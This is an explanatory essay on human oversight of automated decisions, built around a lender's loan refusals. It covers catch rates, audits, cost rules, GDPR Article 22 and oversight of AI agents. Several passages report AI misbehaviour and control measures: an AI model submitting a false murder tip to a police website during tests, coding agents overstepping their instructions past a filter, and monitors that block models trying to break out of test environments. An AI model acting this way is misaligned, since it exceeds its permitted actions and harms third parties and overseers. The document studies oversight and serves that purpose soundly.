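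Suppose the lender halves its system's errors to 120 a month, but its reviewers relax so much that their catch rate drops from 50% to 25%. Then 90 wrongful refusals go out each month instead of 120. That is still an improvement, but the reviewers now correct only 30 refusals a month, down from 120, for the same 500 hours of work.

### Green's objection and the question of blame

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this assumption. If so, requiring a reviewer creates what Green calls "a loophole" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues) that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

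IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. EDPS says the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch bad recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them. The presence of a doctor made an inadequate system seem safe enough to use. An organisation that expects its staff to correct errors also has less reason to test the software properly before it goes live.

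Reviewers can also be blamed for the system's errors. At a 50% catch rate, each of the lender's four reviewers approves about 30 wrongful refusals a month. An applicant who complains may well discover that a named employee pressed "approve" on a file whose bank statements contradicted the refusal. That employee will look careless, even though the other three have approved just as many and all of the errors started with the system. EDPS compares this to investigators labelling a crash "pilot error" and overlooking the training, procedures and cockpit design behind it. It recommends asking why the arrangement allowed the mistake, instead of why the person didn't stop it.

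Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reject the idea that oversight is bound to fail. They point to studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, and to designs that use people more selectively. In one such design, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when the software limited their options like this. Their main reply is that oversight can work when the reviewer has the power, information, self-control and intentions described earlier.

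Those conditions help a firm see why a review process is failing, but checking them is a poor substitute for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. The NHS readers in the eye-tracking study were experienced, had the full images, could disagree with the AI and presumably wanted to find cancer. Even so, their detection rate for cancers the AI missed dropped to 39%. Arguably the AI had weakened their attention, so one of the conditions was not met, but nobody could have known that without testing them.

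Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less on this point than it first appears. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a rule relies on them to do so. This critique is strongest against a deployer that has no such evidence. If the lender has measured a 50% catch rate, it can truthfully say that review halves its wrongful refusals, though it is still responsible for the 120 that remain. A lender that has not measured its catch rate should not count on reviewers to make up for a system it would otherwise consider too inaccurate.

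### What might raise the catch rate

The 2023 mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the EDPS advises training reviewers on real failures. Dratsch and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the radiologists had seen some errors first, but a lender that introduces its system to new reviewers with a run of correct suggestions should expect them to trust it too much.

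Warning people about the system seems to achieve less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The Joint Research Centre's participants likewise followed an AI that they knew might discriminate. A general warning doesn't help a reviewer with a particular file. It is more useful to show her that the system treats irregular earnings as no earnings, and where to find the figure that proves it. Sterz and colleagues caution that the benefits of training have been inconsistent, so the lender should compare catch rates before and after training.

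The case for making reviewers judge before they see the output is stronger. The NHS readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked unaided, so they were able to catch these errors until the AI's output interfered. It is less certain that reviewers would keep to their initial judgement, given how far the pathologists in the previous section drifted from theirs. This design takes 100 extra hours a month. If it raised the lender's catch rate from 50% to 60%, reviewers would correct 24 more refusals a month at about four hours each, roughly the time the existing review takes per correction. A smaller gain might still be worthwhile for large loans.

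Explanations have a weaker record. Jacobs and colleagues tested several kinds. Only a list of four features from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Clinicians given wrong advice with this explanation scored 0.262. The list was easy to read and made the recommendation look reasoned. The researchers could not show that it was worse than the other explanations, but none of them helped clinicians significantly, even when the advice was correct.

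The EDPS reports mixed findings on whether explanations reduce overreliance on the system. They reduced it in an experiment where tasks were difficult, explanations were simple and participants were rewarded for accuracy, but other research found that they increased it. The effect probably depends largely on whether an explanation gives the reviewer something to check, such as a link from an income figure to the bank statement it came from.

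Planted errors, like the fictional threats in airport X-rays, measure the catch rate and may also improve it. EDPS gives no figures on whether the airport screeners find more real threats as a result. But feedback on each planted error would be useful in itself, because professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

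If the lender planted 60 wrong refusals a month among the 3,000 real ones, reviewing the planted ones would take ten hours. If the reviewers caught 30, the lender could estimate that the team catches 50% of such errors, give or take about 13 percentage points. For one reviewer with 15 planted files, the margin is about 25 points either way, so one month's results can't justify disciplining anyone. The results are more informative when the whole team misses the same file, which suggests a problem with the screen or the training.

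The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Ghanem proposes a test of this for software testing, which divides the rate at which a checker misses the system's own errors by the rate at which she misses independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 means that the system's errors are no harder for her to find. If the lender's reviewers miss 20% of planted errors, but a second look at confirmed refusals shows that they miss 50% of the system's errors, the ratio is 2.5. The lender has then been planting errors that are too easy to spot, such as a missing signature, while its system makes mistakes that look like ordinary refusals. It can fix this by basing the next month's test files on wrong refusals that applicants have successfully challenged.

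## Supervising decisions as they run or afterwards

Reading every refusal takes the lender 500 hours a month and, at a 50% catch rate, still misses 120 wrongful refusals. The lender could instead send the letters by default and have a supervisor watch the system. This can take far less time, but she needs good records and something that prompts her to look at them.

### Records and alerts

For each application, the log should record the data the system used, its score and reasons, the version of the software and its settings, the time, and anything a person did afterwards. The version is easy to overlook, but an analyst who learns in June that a setting introduced in April misreads self-employed earnings will need it to find the refusals made under that setting. The log should also distinguish refusals that a supervisor read and left unchanged from those nobody opened, since applicants receive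 the same letter in both cases.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to monitor and audit machine learning in use. It notes that a model can get worse when its incoming data changes, even if nothing obviously fails and measures such as processor and memory use stay normal. The lender therefore has to base its alerts on the applications and decisions themselves, for example on the share of applicants with no recorded income. The EDPS also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, unless someone has built in a step that hands the case to a person.

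An alert on the total number of refusals can miss a serious fault. The system normally refuses 150 of the day's 500 applications, with a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone (√(500 × 0.3 × 0.7)). If the lender sets the alert at three standard deviations above normal, it triggers at 181 refusals. A fault that doubled the wrongful refusals would add 12 a day, for a total of 162, which is too few to trigger the alert.

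Counting refusals separately for smaller groups can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose 50 of the day's applicants are self-employed, the system normally refuses 20 of them, and all 12 extra refusals fall in this group. A rise from 20 to 32 is about 3.5 standard deviations, enough to trigger an alert on the first day. But checking 40 groups each working day would produce about one false alarm a month by chance alone, so the lender should pick groups where it has reason to expect a fault.

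### Two months to find a false tip

Without an alert, even a complete record may go unread for a long time. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from the company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

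The police and Anthropic each had a record of what happened. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the site's tip records, marked as spam. Anthropic had a transcript, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company used it to conclude that the model was probably producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

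Anthropic had also set limits in advance. It told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The spam filter kept the tip from reaching investigators, so the harm was small. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A delay as long as the one with the false tip would be expensive for the lender if it happened with loan decisions. There are 50 working days between 18 July and 28 September, so a fault that added 12 wrongful refusals a day would harm 600 people before anybody noticed.

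### What the supervisor can do about an alert

The alert has to reach someone who is at work, understands it and has the authority to act on it before the day's letters leave. Software can give her more time by acting first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, while separate monitors check past transcripts. The lender's software could similarly hold every refusal letter to a self-employed applicant when the number of those refusals jumps. For those letters the switch becomes a gate, because none goes out until she releases it.

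She then has several ways to intervene:

- She can veto a single refusal, which helps that applicant and nobody else.
- She can pause the system. Pausing all refusals makes 150 people a day wait, whereas pausing only those of self-employed applicants affects 32.
- She can roll the software back to an earlier version. This works if the fault arrived with an update, but not if a salary data feed has failed.
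- She can lower the score an applicant needs for a loan. Some wrongly refused applicants will now pass, but so will some who cannot afford the repayments, and an applicant whose income the system records as zero will probably still fail.

Supervisors need more than one way to intervene, because vetoing individual decisions is a weak response to a fault that affects hundreds of files, and they may hesitate to pause the whole system over a fault that affects only a few.

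A veto window only helps with letters that someone reads in time. One supervisor who has 125 hours a month and spends ten minutes on each file can read about 37 of the day's 150 refusals. If she picks them at random and catches half of the errors she sees, she will see about three of the 12 wrong refusals and stop one or two. The other 113 letters go out unread. Reading them all would take as many staff as approval does.

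Live monitoring of totals takes less time, but it detects only changes from the normal level, so it cannot find the lender's usual 240 errors, which are already part of that level. The table compares these arrangements with an audit of a sample. It does not account for errors that the supervisor reads but misses.

| Arrangement | What the supervisor examines | Hours a month | Usual wrongful refusals within reach |
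|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Totals, and files behind an alert | Depends on the number of alerts | Almost none of the 240 |
| Veto window, fully staffed | All 3,000 refusals before they leave | 500 | 240 |
| Veto window, one supervisor | About 750 refusals before they leave | 125 | About 60 |
| Monthly audit of 5% | 150 refusals after they have left | 25 | About 12 |

### What a 5% sample finds

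A random 5% of the month's 3,000 refusals is 150 cases, about 12 of them wrongful. Even if the supervisor catches every wrongful refusal in the sample and the lender reopens them all, the audit directly helps only 5% of the 240 people harmed. If she catches half, it helps about six people. EDPS similarly objects that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

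The sample is much better at showing that something has gone wrong with the system. If *n* is the number of cases and *p* the share in which the supervisor finds an error, the number she finds has a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 150 cases and an 8% error rate, a supervisor who catches every error normally finds 12, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If the error rate doubles to 16%, she expects to find 24, about 3.6 standard deviations above normal. If she catches only half the errors, she normally finds six, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and expects to find 12 when the error rate doubles. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above normal, so the increase is harder to tell from an unlucky month.

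Suppose the lender investigates only when the count is at least three standard deviations above normal. The perfect supervisor then has about a 70% chance of detecting the doubling in its first month, and the one who catches half has about a one-in-three chance. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raises the second supervisor's chance to about two in three, but causes a false alarm roughly every two years. That seems a good result for 25 hours' work a month.

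Small changes are harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 8% to 10%, 60 more people a month receive a wrongful refusal, but the sample contains on average only three more, which is less than one standard deviation. For that rise to equal three standard deviations, the sample would need about 1,650 cases, more than half of all refusals. Sampling can also miss faults that affect small groups. If a fault affects 30 applicants in a month, a 5% sample has about a 21% chance of including none of them.

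EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Suppose 20% of the lender's 600 low-confidence refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 2,400. A supervisor who reviews 100 cases from the first group and 50 from the second should see about 22 wrongful refusals instead of 12, in the same 25 hours.

To estimate the overall error rate from that sample, she has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. Without weighting, 22 errors in 150 cases would suggest a rate of 15%, when the true rate is 8%. The weighted estimate is a little less precise than one from a purely random sample, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points instead of 2.2. Checking cases with low confidence scores also misses the errors that come with high scores. A system that counts irregular earnings as zero may refuse an applicant with a high confidence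 score, which is a good reason to keep drawing some cases at random.

### Reopening earlier decisions

Once the supervisor knows why the system went wrong, she can find wrongly refused applicants who weren't in the sample. Suppose four of the 12 wrongful refusals she found involved self-employed earnings, which suggests about 80 such cases in the month. The log lists all 400 refusals of self-employed applicants. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 67 hours, or about 50 minutes for each of the 80 wrongful refusals. Approval takes just over four hours for each refusal it corrects. The search takes less time because the reviewers know which files to open and which figure to check.

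Changing the setting does nothing for those 80, so the lender needs a separate procedure for reviewing past decisions. Someone must have the authority to order a search, decide how far back it goes, and have staff redo the decisions and write to the applicants. It makes sense to start the search from the date the fault began, not the date of the audit. By the time they hear from the lender, some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms, and a late offer may be of little use to them.

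Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that the tools tend to detect, document or govern one part of the process, and rarely connect a warning to a person accountable for it and to evidence of what that person did. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic use. A lender that buys monitoring software should still ask who will act on its warnings.

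### Watching a system that rarely fails

The calculations above assume a steady catch rate, which is optimistic. If the system's error rate doubles while the supervisor's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, she still finds six errors in her sample, so the lender's audit looks normal even though the system is making twice as many errors.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is difficult. A firm installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. The operator cannot verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She also observed that operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate.

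The lender's supervisor is better off in one respect, because she can compare an income figure with a bank statement if she has ten minutes, even though she may be unable to reproduce a credit score. Bainbridge's objection therefore applies more strongly to live supervision than to an audit, where there is more time. An audit still needs people who know how to judge a loan application, and a lender may gradually run out of them if its staff no longer judge applications themselves.

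People also become less vigilant when failures are rare. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was in the car to watch the road and take over if necessary, but EDPS reports that investigators found she had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, but it also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to ensure that she was supervising the car.

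The comparison is limited because a safety driver has far less time to react than a supervisor who has until five o'clock to stop a letter. But the finding about Uber's system still applies to the lender, which has to know whether anyone is watching and can't learn that from a rota. The EDPS suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks or simulated anomalies that test whether a supervisor is following events. Besides planting errors in individual files, the lender could simulate a failed salary feed on the dashboard and time how long someone takes to pause the refusals. This would also test whether the pause works.

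Reviewing decisions afterwards still strains attention. Faas and colleagues suggest that live supervision is dull because little happens, while reviewing logs is dull because it is repetitive. The tutors in their study, who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, described the work as tiring, boring and like a chore, even though they had a fair amount of freedom and a manageable workload. One tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

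### What a better interface changed for the tutors

The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the three months. Eight tutors each reading the minimum of five conversations a week for twelve weeks would cover 480, or about 19%, so this too was supervision by sample. In week 9, Faas and colleagues gave the tutors a new interface and used their feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it would keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

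The most popular addition was a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, for example by length. It made the work more interesting. But if the lender's supervisors chose all their own files, the errors they found would be a poor guide to the system's overall error rate. A sensible compromise would be to assign the random sample and let supervisors choose any further files.

Tutors also responded well to a page for sharing conversations with each other, which gave them a sense of community. They had already been swapping anonymised conversations through private channels, and the page moved this to a place the university could control. They welcomed an inbox with comments on their feedback but wanted comments more often. They made less use of a button for saving conversations for later, and one tutor valued it mainly as a way to bring cases to colleagues.

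Tutors could also directly message a student whom the assistant might have misled. Faas and colleagues had hoped this would bring tutors closer to students, but the students were anonymous and could not reply. Some tutors still found the messages useful because they could respond to a particular mistake, whereas they could not see what happened to their ordinary feedback.

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher and one rated it the same. But they still doubted whether their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can make up for feedback that doesn't regularly change the system. The evidence is thin because the study had only eight people, about three weeks on the new interface and no comparison group. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Still, a lender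 can easily tell its supervisors each month which of their findings led to a change and how many applicants got a new decision as a result.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but that someone in charge has to set the standard. The lender likewise needs a standard for borderline refusals. Unless it defines a wrongful refusal before the audit begins, a rise from 12 errors to 24 may mean only that a stricter supervisor has taken over.

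## Choosing between approval and supervision

Approving every refusal takes the lender 500 hours a month. A monthly audit takes 25 hours but doesn't stop any letters from going out. The lender could sensibly approve some kinds of refusal and only supervise others, so it needs a way to decide which kinds need approval.

### Singapore's matrix

PDPC suggests placing each kind of decision on a two-by-two matrix, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. The firm then chooses between a human in the loop, a human over the loop and a human out of the loop, where the software decides and nobody can override it. In PDPC's worked example, an online shop recommends food. A poor recommendation does little harm because customers still choose what to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop however often its recommendations are poor. By contrast, PDPC expects a doctor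 to make the final decision when using AI to suggest diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition.

The matrix is less helpful to the lender. A wrongful refusal is worse than a bad food recommendation but usually less serious than a wrong diagnosis, and the matrix doesn't show whether 8% is a high probability.

Decisions in the same box of the matrix may also need different treatment. A bank can unblock a wrongly blocked card after a phone call, but a job wrongly refused to one applicant soon goes to somebody else. In a footnote to the matrix, PDPC mentions whether harm is reversible, and adds that approval is unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. But it doesn't explain how to weigh these points against probability and severity.

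A system can make too many decisions for people to approve each one. The ride-hailing company Grab allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, Grab would need over 800 people reviewing at any moment, and the main benefit would be sparing passengers slightly worse matches. PDPC reports that Grab left humans out of the loop but continuously reviews the model's performance. Baum and Laux would probably count that review as human supervision after the fact.

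The matrix also leaves out whether a reviewer can judge the case. PDPC says elsewhere that a human in the loop needs enough information, such as the factors the AI used and their weights. That may not be sufficient, because the lender's reviewer can't tell from the weights whether a predicted default is right. Approval works much better against errors she can check, such as a misread income.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) take a similar approach to PDPC's, recommending approval for medium and high risks and supervision for low ones. They acknowledge that human review can cause dangerous delays in a medical emergency. This is a problem for any scheme that always requires more approval as risk rises, because some of the riskiest decisions are also urgent.

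### A rule for comparing the costs

The lender can compare approval and supervision by estimating what each costs per case, including the losses to applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Lender's figure |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of reviewing one case | €8 |
| w | Cost of the delay while a case waits | €2 |
| m | Cost of supervision per case | €0.50 |
| p | Probability that the system's decision is wrong | 8% |
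| d | Catch rate | 50% |
| r | Chance that somebody corrects a wrong decision later | 15% |
| H | Loss if nobody ever corrects it | €600 |
| h | Loss per day until correction | €5 |
| T | Days until correction | 30 |

With approval, the lender pays for the review and everyone waits. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the errors, and each of these costs H. The expected cost per case is

c + w + p(1 − d)H

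With supervision, every error takes effect. A share r of the people affected get a correction after T days and lose h × T, while the rest lose H. The expected cost per case is

m + p[r·h·T + (1 − r)H]

Approval is worth it when the first cost is lower than the second. Moving m to the left and the losses to the right gives

c + w − m < p[(d − r)H + r·h·T]

The left side is the extra cost of approving a case. On the right, (d − r)H reflects how many more people avoid a permanent loss when reviewers catch errors than when the lender waits for later corrections, and r·h·T is the loss people suffer under supervision while they wait for a correction.

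For the lender, the left side is 8 + 2 − 0.5 = €9.50, and the bracket on the right is 0.35 × 600 + 0.15 × 5 × 30 = €232.50. Approval is therefore cheaper when the probability of error exceeds 9.5/232.5, or about 4.1%. At 8%, approval costs €34.00 a refusal and supervision €43.10, so using approval for all 3,000 refusals saves €27,300 a month. Suppose only 2% of refusals are wrong among applicants on a public insolvency register. Approval then costs €16.00 a refusal and supervision €11.15, so the lender should use supervision for this group.

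The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only 25% of errors, the threshold would rise to about 11.5%, and approval would no longer be worthwhile for the lender's ordinary refusals. At an error rate of 8%, approval is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 31% of errors. A lender that has never measured its catch rate can't use the rule with confidence.

H is also hard to estimate. It might include the extra interest an applicant pays elsewhere, or the income she loses because she can't repair her van. If H were €1,200, the threshold would fall to about 2.1%. The lender should try several plausible values, and if the answer changes, it should say openly that it is making a judgement.

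### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that nobody later corrects an error the reviewer missed. In practice, some applicants affected by these errors will complain too. If they have the same 15% chance of a correction, approval becomes more attractive and the threshold drops from 4.1% to about 3.6%. The threshold drops less if whoever handles the complaint trusts the earlier approval and looks less carefully.

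Reviewers also override correct decisions, which counts against approval. If they overturn 5% of the lender's correct refusals, and the resulting loans lose an average of €100 each, the errors add €4.60 to the cost of approving each refusal, about half of approval's €9.10 advantage. The advantage disappears if the average loss is just under €200.

An average can hide the fact that some groups are harmed more than others. Suppose 80 of the lender's 400 refusals of self-employed applicants (20%) are wrong, compared with about 6% of its other 2,600 refusals. People with little money may also lose more from the same mistake. Both points favour human approval for the groups that bear the most harm, even where the average is below the threshold.

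The lender pays for reviewers, but applicants bear most of the losses in H, so a lender that counts only its own losses will set H far too low and choose supervision too often. The rule protects applicants only if the lender counts their losses as fully as its own.

Finally, some protections should apply whatever they cost. A low error rate does not remove any right a person has to human involvement, and the rule applies only to choices the law leaves open. This is another reason to favour approval, or at least a human decision for anyone who asks. An efficient process may also be unacceptable, even with a human reviewer, because it treats people in a degrading way, for example by rejecting them for a protected characteristic that happens to predict repayment.

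### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Many firms would rather not use one arrangement for every case. Routing by confidence lets the system decide cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe clinical trials in which software processes most reports of non-serious side effects and flags those it cannot handle, such as a report that might be serious after all. The flagged reports need the reviewer's approval, while she at most supervises the processing of the others.

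Routing can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose again that 20% of the lender's 600 low-confidence refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 2,400. Reviewing only the 600 takes 100 hours instead of 500. Under the cost rule, it saves €22,200 a month, about four-fifths of what the lender would save by requiring human approval for all 3,000 refusals.

But each group contains 120 wrongful refusals, and those in the high-confidence group are now sent without human review. A confidence score usually measures how clearly the data point to an answer, not whether the data are correct. A new fault in the income data could therefore add 12 wrongful refusals a day, none of which would reach a reviewer.

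A filter can also detect a dangerous action and still wrongly allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that examines an action closely only if a quick first check flags it. The filter let through 17% of 52 real cases in which a coding agent had overstepped its instructions, mostly because it wrongly treated the user as having consented.

The lender should therefore also route cases for reasons that don't depend on the system's confidence. It could send a reviewer a random sample of confident refusals, along with every refusal where the applicant has no recorded income but the bank statements show regular deposits. If clearly more than 4.1% of confident refusals in the sample are wrong, the lender should require human approval for those too. At 5% the choice is close, and a small sample can't reliably distinguish 5% from 4%. Reviewers who see only difficult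 files may have a lower catch rate than the average suggests, so the lender should measure their rate separately.

### From loans to emergency braking

Other automated decisions differ from loans mainly in how much waiting costs and whether anyone can repair a mistake.

| Decision | Cost of waiting | Chance of repairing an error | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Usually small | Moderate, if the applicant complains | Approval where errors are common enough |
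| Rejecting a job applicant | Usually small | Low | Approval that covers rejections |
| Blocking a payment | High if it is fraud | High, because the customer notices | Supervision, with approval before closing an account |
| Removing a post | Depends on the content | Possible, but often too late | Immediate removal for some content, approval for the rest |
| Emergency braking | A collision | None | Limits in advance and audits afterwards |

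In hiring, an applicant rarely learns that the system misjudged her, so r is close to zero. With the lender's other figures, approval would then pay for itself once the error rate reaches about 3.2%. If losing the chance of a job costs €3,000, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the recruitment software company X0PA keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. X0PA also trains users to watch for unusual career paths that its software may misread. This training helps an applicant with such a career path only if recruiters look at the people the software ranked low, and a recruiter who approves a list of ten names may not have reviewed anyone missing from it.

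For fraud, Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend supervision so that checks don't slow down payments. The figures support this where customers can quickly lift a wrong block. Suppose 90% of wrongly blocked customers lift the block within a day and lose €20, while the rest lose €600, for an average loss of €78. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong blocks saves an average of €39 per wrong block. Even if half of all blocks were wrong, approval would save only about €20 per block, or €12 after paying for the extra review. If payments go through while they wait for a reviewer, thefts averaging more than €24 would outweigh that saving. But approval adds little delay to a decision to permanently close a customer's account, because the firm can keep the temporary block in place while a person decides.

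In content moderation, delay can do harm whether a post is left up or taken down. A threat can spread while it waits for a reviewer, and restoring a wrongly removed post about today's election 30 days later does little to undo the harm. Immediate removal makes sense for exact copies of images that people have already judged illegal. A post that quotes an insult to condemn it needs a human reviewer who understands the context, because an automated system may assign high confidence to a wrong decision. If such a post is spreading quickly, the platform could limit its reach until a reviewer decides.

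Emergency braking leaves no time for approval. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to answer a prompt. The manufacturer has to set the conditions for braking in advance, test them, and study collisions and false alarms afterwards. For safety-critical systems in general, PDPC recommends letting a person take control or, where that isn't possible, making sure the system can shut down safely. Shutting down a car's software in fast traffic may be unsafe, so engineers also have to design a safe state for the car to enter.

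### Agents that take many actions

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, updating a database and sending messages. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each of 50 actions independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But having a person approve every action means interrupting them 50 times during work the agent was supposed to do for them.

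IMDA's framework for agents, published in January 2026 and revised in May, describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent asks before significant steps. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or when something fails. At the fourth, it works alone while people observe or audit it. IMDA refers to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is.

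IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for any others the user specifies. In assessing risk, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation, because a sent email is harder to undo. The lender's refusal letter is irreversible in the same sense, even if the lender can offer a loan later. IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

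Approval can turn into supervision without anyone planning it. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval of a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the computer, is permanent for that command or project, and similar commands then run by default. Tencent partly addresses this with monitoring that requires new approval if a later command looks suspicious.

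Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make people worse at supervising them. The user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, its tools and what it has already done. After repeated prompts she learns to approve quickly, and she loses practice at the work she is supposed to judge. If developers then treat her approvals as signs of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to approve. This last step is plausible but not established. Much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other kinds of automation.

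Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is under way. They also doubt that more explanations will solve the problem, since tired users may not read them. They suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all its changes together, and that users take breaks and regularly practise without AI. They also recommend tracking reviewers' behaviour, but warn that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance.

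Usage data show people moving away from approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which then asked for approval by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring, which fits the figures, but the interruption rates don't measure how many errors people caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

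The same analysis covered nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and it did not always have information about a customer's safeguards. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This resembles routing by confidence, though Anthropic accepts that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

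Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission, most of which are probably harmless. To test attention directly, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Software that automatically checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

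Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues would expect the decline within sessions, and a catch rate this low would make human approval nearly useless. With a 13.6% catch rate and the lender's other figures, approval would be worth its cost only if about two-thirds of refusals were wrong.

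People seem to engage more when an agent asks for approval less often and for more at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

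Checkpoints also need to come early enough to catch errors before later steps rely on them. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract information from clients' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. IMDA reports that people review the work after the system has assessed the documents and again before final approval. If the lender used an agent for loan applications, an income figure misread at the start could carry through every later step, and the results would still look consistent. The agent could read the documents and calculate income by itself, then stop for a reviewer to compare the figure with the bank statements, and stop again before sending a refusal.

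## When the law requires a person, and what counts as real involvement

In the EU, the main legal limit on the lender's choice between approval and supervision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It prohibits leaving certain decisions to software alone, with three exceptions. A lender that sends out refusals that no employee has read could break this rule, even where supervision is cheaper.

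### Article 22 step by step

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says Article 22 applies only when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, for instance by refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender's 3,000 refusals therefore have the required effect. Its 7,000 approvals probably do too, because each leads to a contract and Article 22 does not require the effect to be harmful.

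Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful rather than token. Involvement is meaningful when the person taking part has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. If a reviewer must approve each decision but approves them all without reading them, the law still treats those decisions as made by the software alone.

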